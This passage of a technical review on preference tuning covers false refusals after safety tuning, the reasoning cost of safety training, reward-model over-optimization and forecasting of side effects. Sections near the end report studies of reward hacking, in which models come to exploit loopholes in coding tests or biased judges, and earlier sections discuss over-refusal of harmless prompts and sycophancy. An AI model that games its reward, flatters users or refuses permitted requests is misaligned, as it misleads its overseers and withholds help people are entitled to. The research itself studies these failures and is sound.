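| Mistral 7B | 45, 53, 54, 57 | 48, 49, 49, 52 | 24, 29, 31, 34 |
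| Gemma 2 9B | 46, 61, 58, 61 | 52, 63, 56, 57 | 32, 33, 41, 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58, 63, 75, 81 | 53, 56, 58, 63 | 29, 30, 42, 44 |

In 11 of the 12 cells, the rate was higher with 2,048 examples than with 256. The increase per example usually shrank as the number of examples grew. With bare refusals, Llama's rate rose 14 points over the first 256 additional examples and 7 over the last 1,024. Gemma's rate hardly rose after 512 examples.

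Safety on direct harmful requests had little room to improve over the same range. On two sets of these requests, no model complied more than 6% of the time when trained with 256 safety examples, or more than 4% with 2,048. More data might still have helped against disguised requests. On four tests of such requests, the Llama and Mistral models trained with 256 examples gave harmful answers to between 15% and 27% of prompts on average, depending on the kind of refusal in their training data.

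These false refusal rates are high partly because Kim and Kim counted an answer as a refusal if it included any disclaimer or ethical caution, even when it also gave the requested information. Their rates are therefore not comparable with the full refusal rates in XSTest or the keyword-based refusal counts in OR-Bench.

The type of answer usually mattered more than the number of examples. With 256 examples, removing the refusal phrase but keeping the explanation lowered Llama's false refusals from 60% to 35%. Shorter explanations worked about as well, so length didn't cause the drop. Kim and Kim argue that a stock opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" teaches the model to react to surface features. Moving the phrase to the end of the answer also lowered the rate, to 44%.

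Naming the requested action in the explanation reduced false refusals further. Llama refused 25% of harmless prompts with explanations such as "counterfeiting money is illegal", compared with 37% with generic ones such as "this kind of behavior is illegal". However, the specific explanations also raised compliance with direct harmful requests by one to five points in Llama and Mistral.

### The cost to reasoning

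Safety tuning can also make a model worse at reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety tuning to after it. The tax is zero if performance stays the same or improves.

*Safety Tax* (2025) trained models to reason and then tuned them for safety. The reasoning training made the models less safe. Safety tuning restored much of the lost safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning tests. Tuning on direct refusals made the models safer than tuning on SafeChain, a set of answers generated by a DeepSeek-R1 model, but it also reduced reasoning accuracy more.

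One possible explanation is that SafeChain resembles what a reasoning model already writes, so training on it changes the model less. The paper suggests this for DeepSeek's own models, but notes that SafeChain also improved safety less in the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The shortness of direct refusals is a less convincing explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that other researchers got a better trade-off from safety data with shorter reasoning.

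One proposed way to preserve reasoning ability during safety tuning is to freeze the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* describes another method, which first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples with automatically checked rewards. The safety tax compares reasoning ability before and after safety tuning, so it doesn't show how the loss changes with the amount of tuning.

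### Changing the trade-off

Adding safety examples makes a model safer but also makes it refuse more harmless prompts, and removing them has the opposite effect. Other changes can reduce false refusals without making the model less safe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's tuned version of one of the models in the table, refused 17% of the harmless prompts in Kim and Kim's test and complied with at most 7% of the direct harmful requests. Meta's full training recipe evidently gave a better trade-off than fine-tuning on a small set of refusals.

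The most direct way to reduce false refusals is to add harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones. In the earlier illustration with 2,000 safety examples, 91% of the training requests containing "kill" had refusals as answers. Adding 200 harmless requests with the same word would lower this to 48%, and the model would have to use the rest of the sentence to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that a shortage of such examples contributed to their models' false refusals, but they didn't test this.

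Meta generated safe answers by putting a safety instruction before the prompt. On harmless prompts, the instruction caused more false refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial prompts and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

Rule-based rewards score each response by the criteria for that kind of request. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes turning a written policy into simple statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology, judgmental language or disallowed content. Researchers fit a safety reward to these features and combine it with a reward model trained only for helpfulness. For example, if a request calls for a refusal, a refusal with a brief apology might score 7, minus a point for each fault such as a judgmental tone. A response with disallowed content would score 1.

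A policy can also specify that the model should answer a borderline request, and the rules can then penalize a refusal. This avoids applying a single trade-off between helpfulness and safety to every request, but a person or model still has to classify each one. If a classifier relies on alarming words, the reward will reproduce the same false refusals.

Safe-completion training lets the model give a partial answer instead of only answering fully or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) presents a reward that penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as general information or a safer alternative. This changes the curve. In the earlier example with w = 10, suppose the model can also give a partial answer that is worth 0.6 points and carries a tenth of the harm. It then refuses only requests that look more than 60% likely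 to be harmful, instead of 10%. But it gives full answers only below 4.4%, so requests between 4.4% and 10% now get partial answers instead of full ones.

The paper reports that GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and was much more helpful. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the paper's controlled experiments, which also favoured safe completions, are better evidence for the method. The measured fall in false refusals would still depend on how responses are scored. XSTest's annotators could label a cautious partial answer a partial refusal, and Kim and Kim's judge would count it as a refusal.

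*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. It adjusts the model's internal activations so that the model explains its refusals and offers alternatives. A user with a harmless request would get a more useful refusal, but not necessarily an answer.

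## The effect of policy size and reward model size

Many of the dose-response curves above come from models of a single size, often seven or eight billion parameters. Deployed models can be much larger, so developers need to know whether a curve measured on a small model also applies to a large one.

In RLHF and best-of-n, the policy and the reward model can be scaled separately. A larger reward model may judge answers more accurately, while a larger policy may write better answers or find more of the reward model's mistakes. DPO has no separate reward model, so the two sizes can't be varied independently.

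### Reward model size and the peak in gold reward

When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the reward model, larger reward models generally led to a higher gold reward. Each coefficient of the best-of-n formula changed by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. In the reinforcement learning formula, R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b*·ln *d*), a single value of the coefficient *a* fitted every size, and *b* fell as the reward model grew.

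A lower b moves the peak to a higher KL. Suppose that a = 1 and larger reward models reduce b from 0.5 to 0.3.

| b | Gain at 1 nat | Gain at 4 nats | Gain at 25 nats | Peak gain | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.36 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.59 | 3.09 | 106 |

Under weak optimization, the largest of these reward models offers little benefit, but at 25 nats it gives more than two and a half times the gain of the smallest. A small error in estimating b also leads to a large error in predicting where the gold reward will peak and start to fall.

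In the best-of-n formula, the peak gain is a²/(4b). A caption in the paper gives a/(2b), which is the peak's position on the √KL axis. In the earlier best-of-n example with a = 1, halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the peak gain to 2.5, but reaching the new peak would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. At n = 64, halving b raises the gain only from 1.15 to 1.46.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They interpret the lower b for larger reward models as a sign that these models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

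The coefficient b can't keep falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, because it would eventually reach zero and the formula would predict no over-optimization. The experiment may also overstate the advantage of large reward models. The gold model came from the same GPT-3 family, so its judgments may have been easier for the largest reward models to copy than human judgments would be.

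Fresh comparisons could partly make up for a small reward model. If developers train a new reward model k times during a run, each time on new comparisons, a simplified calculation by Gao and colleagues gives an extra gain of

b · d · ln k

This increase is larger when b is larger, so small reward models benefit more. In the example above, four rounds over a total of d = 5 would raise the gain from 0.98 to 4.4 for b = 0.5, and from 2.59 to 4.7 for b = 0.3. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the values of d from each round add up to the total. The researchers didn't test either assumption in repeated rounds of training.

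### When a larger reward model needs more data

A larger reward model doesn't help if it has too few comparisons to learn from. Gao and colleagues found a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons for reward models of every size. Above it, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold wasn't substantially lower for larger models, but the researchers warn that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to their setup.

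Training for longer on the same comparisons reduced the reward model's loss much less than training on more comparisons. A reward model that gives both responses equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

Above the threshold, reward model size and training data may be partly interchangeable. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this.

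Aouad and colleagues tested newer reward models, based on Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their rule that the peak gold reward grows with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, held at all three sizes. Under best-of-n with noiseless labels, it explained 99.2%, 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation, respectively.

These results show little sign of a threshold at 2,000 comparisons. Each fit used ten reward models, about three of them trained on roughly 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If those three had gained nothing and the rest had improved along a straight line, the formula would have explained only about 96% of the variation. It explained clearly more than that for the two smaller sizes, but the result for the largest is too close to 96% to rule out a threshold. Newer pre-trained models may need fewer comparisons to learn what a good answer looks like.

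The three sizes could have similar fits but different peaks. The formula has a free intercept and slope for each size, so a larger reward model could have a much higher curve of the same shape. The theory behind the formula has no term for reward model size. It gives an upper limit on what any reward model can learn from M comparisons, assuming that these comparisons are the only source of information about which answers are good. But a pre-trained model also has general knowledge, and a larger one usually has more.

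Size could enter the theory through p, the fraction of compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well the comparisons generalize across prompts. If a larger reward model doubled p, the effect would be the same as doubling M, which raises the useful KL budget by about 0.7 nats. The benefit is unknown without an estimate of p at each size.

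A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5 model to answer factual questions, using reward models trained for different numbers of steps. All three sizes did best with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. The researchers didn't vary reward model size, and they judged the policies with other reward models that were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. Their result is a reason to test a larger reward model by training a policy with it, since accuracy on held-out comparisons may not be enough to predict how well the policy will do.

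### Two policy sizes with the same reward model

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy over-optimizes sooner, as might be expected if it is better at finding answers that exploit the reward model. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, and saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between the small reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same. In this experiment, the larger policy was no more prone to over-optimization at a given KL.

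If the horizontal axis had shown training steps, the larger policy would have seemed to over-optimize later, because it moved fewer nats from its reference model in the same number of steps.

Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may differ from a smaller one only in modeling the human demonstrations used in SFT better, and that tuning then reweights the answers of both in much the same way. This would explain the larger policy's higher starting point and the similar peaks. They caution that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

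Gao and colleagues also doubt that their results would hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not. Such policies might cause abrupt changes that the smooth formulas miss. As a precedent from other kinds of reinforcement learning, they cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found phase transitions, or sudden shifts, in some environments.

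### Model size in DPO

Model size made a bigger difference in DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With the same values of β, the smallest model reached much higher KL, won far fewer comparisons and started to over-optimize almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

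This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters in RLHF. A DPO model acts as its own reward model, so a larger one may over-optimize less for the same reason that a larger reward model moves the peak to a higher KL in RLHF. The DPO experiments can't separate this explanation from an effect of the policy itself.

### Similar KL, different outcomes

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used the same three sizes of Pythia model but found no steady trend with size. They trained the models to summarize Reddit posts with a version of RLHF that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for unpredictable answers:

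r(x, y) − (β/|y|) · ln π(y | x)

where |y| is the length of the answer. The bonus is larger for answers that the policy considers less probable. Unlike the KL penalty, it doesn't pull the policy back towards the reference model.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, training was stable for the smallest and largest models, and the smallest improved on its SFT version. But the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely at a similar KL. It failed to beat its SFT version at any of the six bonus strengths, even when the researchers halved the learning rate. With an ordinary KL penalty, the same model trained stably at a learning rate ten times higher.

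Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the KL a policy can safely reach depends on the model. Their results show that a KL budget chosen for one model may fail on another, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the pair ran each configuration only once. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at all six strengths, so bad luck in a single run is unlikely to explain the failure. But those runs probably shared an SFT model and a reward model, and a flaw in either would have affected all of them.

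A second experiment supports the idea that the 2.8-billion-parameter setup was fragile. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus to reward predictable answers, the smallest model trained well even at the higher learning rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still either failed to improve or over-optimized.

The entropy bonus also doesn't explain why the other models were stable. The smallest model did about as well without the bonus when the learning rate was low, so the low learning rate probably kept it stable.

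### Side effects at different sizes

Gold reward and win rates measure overall quality, and other qualities may depend on size differently. In the DPO experiments, an answer's length predicted the change in its log probability much better in the one-billion-parameter model than in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that limited capacity makes a model rely more on simple features, as a small KL budget does.

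When the researchers added a length penalty to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it still over-optimized, possibly more than without the penalty. It also did worse than the uncorrected model at low KL.

Other side effects don't consistently shrink as models grow. In summarization experiments by Kirk and colleagues, RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike in the smallest OPT model but not in the largest. Perez and colleagues found that larger models repeated the user's opinions more often. Fulay and colleagues found a political lean in reward models, which usually grew with model size. A developer therefore can't assume that every side effect will be milder in a larger model, or that a small model will reveal all the problems of a large one.

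### Why size is hard to isolate

Researchers can't isolate the effect of model size by keeping all other training settings the same, because the best settings depend on size. In the experiments by Çağatan and Akgün, the largest and smallest models were stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but over-optimized at 10⁻⁶. Testing only the higher rate would suggest that size makes no difference, while the lower rate alone would suggest that only the middle size is vulnerable to over-optimization.

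Using the same β doesn't make a comparison between model sizes fair. The smallest DPO model reached a much higher KL than the others at the same β, so part of its poor performance may come from stronger optimization. Comparing models at equal KL removes this difference, but each model's KL is measured from its own reference model, so 10 nats may represent different changes in behaviour when the starting distributions differ.

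A policy's starting quality also affects how much tuning appears to help. Suppose a small policy improves from a gold reward of 0 to 1, and a large one from 0.5 to 1.2. The large policy gains less but ends up better. A chart that sets both starting points to zero would show that the large policy gains less, but not that it ends up better.

Pooling models of different sizes can also create misleading correlations. Among the IPO models in the direct alignment experiments, those that ranked preference pairs more accurately tended to write better summaries, but only because larger models did both better.

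Some experiments change both sizes at once. Gao and colleagues note that *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) scaled the policy together with the reward model. A difference between small and large models in such an experiment could come from either one.

Best-of-n avoids several of these problems. It has no learning rate, and for long answers the same n gives approximately the same KL regardless of policy size. Researchers can also score one fixed set of answers with reward models of different sizes, as Aouad and colleagues did, which keeps the policy and its starting quality the same. However, researchers can't use best-of-n to study side effects that spread through shared weights during training. For those, they need to train each size at several learning rates and penalty strengths, with repeated runs, and compare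 the curves both at equal KL and at each model's best settings.

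## Telling gradual decline from thresholds and reversals

A dose-response curve can turn sharply because the model changed abruptly, because the measure has a cut-off, or because the curve combines prompts or training runs that behave differently. If the model changed abruptly, a developer can safely keep tuning up to that point, but if the turn comes from the measure's cut-off, quality was already getting worse before the curve moved.

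### Thresholds made by the measure

Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all 50 of its tokens are right. If errors are independent, the success rate is the per-token accuracy raised to the 50th power. It falls from 95% to 61% to 8% as per-token accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99% to 95%.

How the success rate falls depends on how the per-token error grows. If the error grows tenfold with each dose, from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the success rate goes from 99.5% to 95%, 61% and 0.5%, which looks like a threshold. If the error instead grows by one percentage point with each dose, from zero to 5%, the success rate goes from 100% to 61%, 36%, 22%, 13% and 8%, which looks like an early collapse that levels off, even though the error grew steadily.

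Counting errors above a fixed confidence has a similar effect. A model choosing between two options is more than 95% confident when the margin between their logits exceeds ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Suppose the margins on its wrong answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their average rises by 0.5 per epoch.

| Average margin | Confidence at that margin | Wrong answers above 95% confidence |
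|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.2% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 54% |
| 3.5 | 97% | 87% |

The margin grows by the same amount each time, but most of the rise in the last column comes in two epochs.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this kind of argument to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. On arithmetic problems, the accuracy of GPT-3 models jumped with size when every digit had to be right. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

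Small test sets can also hide a gradual change. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, about one in 200 of its 50-token answers will be entirely correct, and it will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues added test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

Exact match is still a reasonable measure. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a fall from 61% to 8% can be a real loss to users. Counting wrong tokens as well gives earlier warning of the decline.

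### Steep curves without a break

Under the ideal RLHF policy, each answer's probability changes smoothly with tilt strength t, but the curve can still look like a threshold. Suppose one answer in 1,000 shows some behaviour before tuning, and those answers score one point higher than the rest. The behaviour then appears in 0.7% of answers at t = 2, 5% at t = 4, 29% at t = 6, 75% at t = 8 and 96% at t = 10.

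The log odds of the behaviour rise by exactly one per unit of t, so plotting them gives a straight line. When a rate seems to rise suddenly, researchers can plot its log odds. If these follow a straight line, the same pressure was present from the start.

### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

Some jumps remain even after switching to a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested pre-training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) all began to improve at about the same pre-training loss. The last two measures are continuous, so a cut-off in the measure can't explain why improvement began there.

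However, the three measures are not independent evidence, because they all use the probabilities of the answer options. A model that suddenly learns the multiple-choice format would improve on all of them at once without learning new facts.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses more varied measures, including word length, vocabulary and KL divergence. These measures change abruptly at the same point in training, which makes the change harder to attribute to the choice of measure.

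The test for a jump can also depend on a cut-off. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps gives this series 8.5, which is too low to count, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, on which jumps remain under other measures.

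Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation. They trained models many times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. On some tasks, the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew, but a researcher who trained only one model per size would see a jump wherever a run happened to land in the successful cluster.

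They found the same pattern in a small Qwen model. They reset its last layer and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The runs also formed two clusters when measured by loss, which is continuous.

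These studies all concern abilities that models gain, mostly through size or pre-training. Their arguments about measurement apply equally to qualities that decline during preference tuning, but the studies don't show how often such declines are abrupt.

Testing more closely spaced doses is another way to tell a smooth curve from a jump. On a smooth curve, once the gaps between doses are small, halving them roughly halves the change from one dose to the next, whereas a real jump stays the same size however close the doses are.

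### Smooth averages and false reversals

Averaging over prompts can also hide jumps, as in the Llama 2 experiment on safety data. If a model switches abruptly from answering to refusing on each of 100 prompts, but at a different dose for each, the average refusal rate rises gradually.

A real reversal can occur when the covariance between a quality and the reward changes sign, as in the earlier example of persuasive errors. Averaging over runs can produce a false reversal. Suppose successful runs score 70%, 75% and 80% at three increasing doses, and failed runs score zero. If 60%, 40% and 70% of runs succeed, the averages are 42%, 30% and 56%. The average falls and then recovers, although successful runs score higher at each successive dose. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern on a counting task.

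Noise alone can create a peak. If the true curve is flat and a researcher measures it at six doses, the highest value falls at one of the four middle doses two-thirds of the time. With 250 prompts per dose and a rate near 50%, that value will be about four percentage points too high on average. Repeating the measurement with new prompts would show whether the peak is real.

### Designing a dose-response test

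A sound test measures each run at several levels of optimization, including early ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports results at four intermediate checkpoints. Without them, the early peak in its DPO runs would not have been visible. But checkpoints from one run share a training history, so they are not independent experiments. If the learning rate shrinks during training, a checkpoint halfway through a long run also differs from the end of a run half as long.

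Each setting needs repeated runs with different seeds. If half of all runs fail, three runs will all fail or all succeed a quarter of the time. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how much timing can vary when reinforcement learning teaches a model to exploit loopholes in coding tests. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times and recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers used a loophole. When a recipe's ten runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' median steps differed by 23.5% on average.

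Researchers should report both training steps and KL. If a curve bends when plotted against steps but not when plotted against KL, the bend may reflect only how fast the policy was changing.

Researchers should control for answer length because it can affect the measure directly. At a per-token accuracy of 99%, doubling an answer from 50 to 100 tokens lowers the chance that every token is right from 61% to 37%. Researchers can compare answers of similar length or report errors per token. They should also keep the prompt format fixed, since chat templates and system prompts can change a model's confidence and refusals without further training.

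An SFT-only comparison helps separate the effect of the preferences from that of extra training. One option is to train a copy of the starting model on the preferred answers alone, for the same number of steps. The result depends on where those answers come from. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself, while SFT on answers from elsewhere caused more forgetting. They also trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached, so that a poorly chosen learning rate wouldn't skew the comparison.

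Evaluators should split results by prompt type and choose the groups before training. Sycophancy, for example, can rise on prompts where the reward favours agreement and fall on others, leaving the average unchanged.

Researchers should also state beforehand what shape they expect and how they will detect it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for when a policy starts to exploit a biased judge. The researchers fixed 12 pairs of thresholds, each with one threshold for the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and one for the shortcut behaviour. For each pair, they found the first step at which both smoothed signals passed their thresholds, then took the most common step as the onset. Five authors checked the results without knowing where the rule had placed the onset.

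Biases towards a certain tone or certain words had an earlier onset than self-praise. However, an onset is only the point where the measured bias crosses a set level, so even a bias that grows at a constant rate has one.

### What three or six points can decide

Three doses can show that a curve reverses direction if the middle value is above or below both end values by more than the noise. They can't locate the peak or trough, which could lie anywhere between the first and third doses, or test whether the curve is quadratic, because a quadratic can fit any three points exactly.

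Six data points allow some testing of a formula but are often too few to choose between formulas. In Huang and colleagues' ten-epoch DPO run, for example, a quadratic and a curve that grows with the square root of the number of epochs both come within about 0.004 of all six ECE values. At 30 epochs, the square-root curve predicts an ECE of 0.55. The quadratic peaks at about 15 epochs and falls to 0.26 by 30, which would be better than after the first epoch. The data support a slowing rise up to ten epochs but provide almost no evidence about ECE at 30.

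Sometimes the choice of formula hardly matters. For the smallest reward model tested by Aouad and colleagues, √(ln M) and ln M fitted about equally well, where M is the number of comparisons. If both formulas agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, their predicted gains from 600 to 30 million differ by only about 10%. So it's worth checking how far apart two formulas' predictions are at the dose that matters before collecting more data to choose between them.

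### Tests beyond the fitted range

The best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues is still the best test of extrapolation. Their formula held when n was increased 60-fold beyond the values they had used to choose it. However, this increase raised KL only from about 6 to 10 nats, and the square root of KL, on which the formula depends, by about 30%.

For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients at low KL and compared the resulting curves with measurements at higher KL. This is a weaker test, because they had already used the full curves to choose the formula. When they applied the same formulas to the score of the reward model being optimized, the predictions for both methods were consistently too low at higher KL. A formula that extrapolates well for one quantity can therefore fail for another in the same experiment.

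Nothing comparable seems to exist for calibration, diversity or sycophancy. Researchers have fitted curves to DPO win rates and to the forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, but a good fit within the measured range doesn't show that the curve holds beyond it.

A slope measured at a small dose is even less reliable. In the example where the behaviour starts in one answer in 1,000, the initial slope is 0.1 percentage points per unit of t. Extending that slope to t = 10 predicts a share of 1.1%, but the actual share is 96%.

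Mathematical bounds can allow much larger changes than actually occur. At t = 4, the policy has moved about 0.16 nats, so Pinsker's inequality allows a change of up to 28 percentage points, while the actual change is 5. At t = 10, the inequality allows a change of any size. A bound can rule out a large side effect when optimization is weak, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect and can't show that stronger optimization is safe.

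### Rare answers at small n

Best-of-n can only select answers that appear in the sample. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets a higher reward than any other. Best-of-n selects it whenever it appears, which happens 1.6% of the time at n = 16, 6% at n = 64, and 64% at n = 1,024. In a test that stopped at n = 16, these errors would be easy to mistake for noise.

Finding no such answers is weak evidence that they don't exist. If 64 answers to a prompt contain none, the true rate for that prompt could still be as high as 4.6% at the 95% confidence level. Sampling 64 answers to each of 500 prompts gives 32,000 answers, but these can still miss the behaviour if it occurs on only a few kinds of prompt that aren't in the test set.

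Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks that are too rare for a small test to find. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model shows the behaviour, even if it never does so in an ordinary sample. They then extrapolate from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. They assume that −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n, where Q(n) is the highest probability expected among n prompts. For example, if Q is e^(−8), or 0.03%, among 100 prompts and e^(−4), or 1.8%, among 1,000, the forecast is e^(−2), or 14%, among 10,000.

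In 86% of the tests on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Because the forecast relies on only ten of the prompts, a different test set can change it considerably.

The method predicts what happens when a fixed model receives more prompts, not when developers tune it harder. To study tuning, researchers could measure the same probabilities at several checkpoints. This might show a rare behaviour becoming more likely before it appears in ordinary samples.

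### Forecasts from small training runs

The closest work to forecasting side effects from small runs is on reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. SimHack simulates this training without updating a language model. For each coding prompt, it tracks the probabilities that the model solves the task, exploits a loophole or does neither. At each simulated step, it samples answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real runs. These rules include how the result on one prompt affects the others.

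Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted when a 4-billion-parameter model would begin to use loopholes in most of its answers. The predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average over the eight recipes, about half the error from using five real runs of the larger model. The simulator has an advantage here because it can generate 100 runs, while the median of only five is noisy. For unusually early onsets, its predictions were only slightly better than those from the real runs.

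The number of answers per prompt, the learning rate and the order of the prompts all affected when models came to depend on loopholes. Some models that rarely used loopholes before training came to depend on them sooner than models that had used them more often, so the initial rate didn't determine the timing.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) makes a shorter forecast from within a run, using a probe score to predict how often the model will exploit the reward 20 steps later. Among checkpoints that exploited the reward less than 5% of the time but had high probe scores, the rate rose to 37%. Among those with a current rate of 15% to 30% but low scores, the later rate was 25%. Extending the current trend would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

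Neither method has been shown to work for preference tuning. SimHack requires a detector that recognizes each loophole, and the small and large runs must draw on the same pool of prompts. A version for sycophancy or false refusals could similarly track agreement or refusal, but qualities such as diversity and calibration depend on many answers together, so they would need a different model of training.
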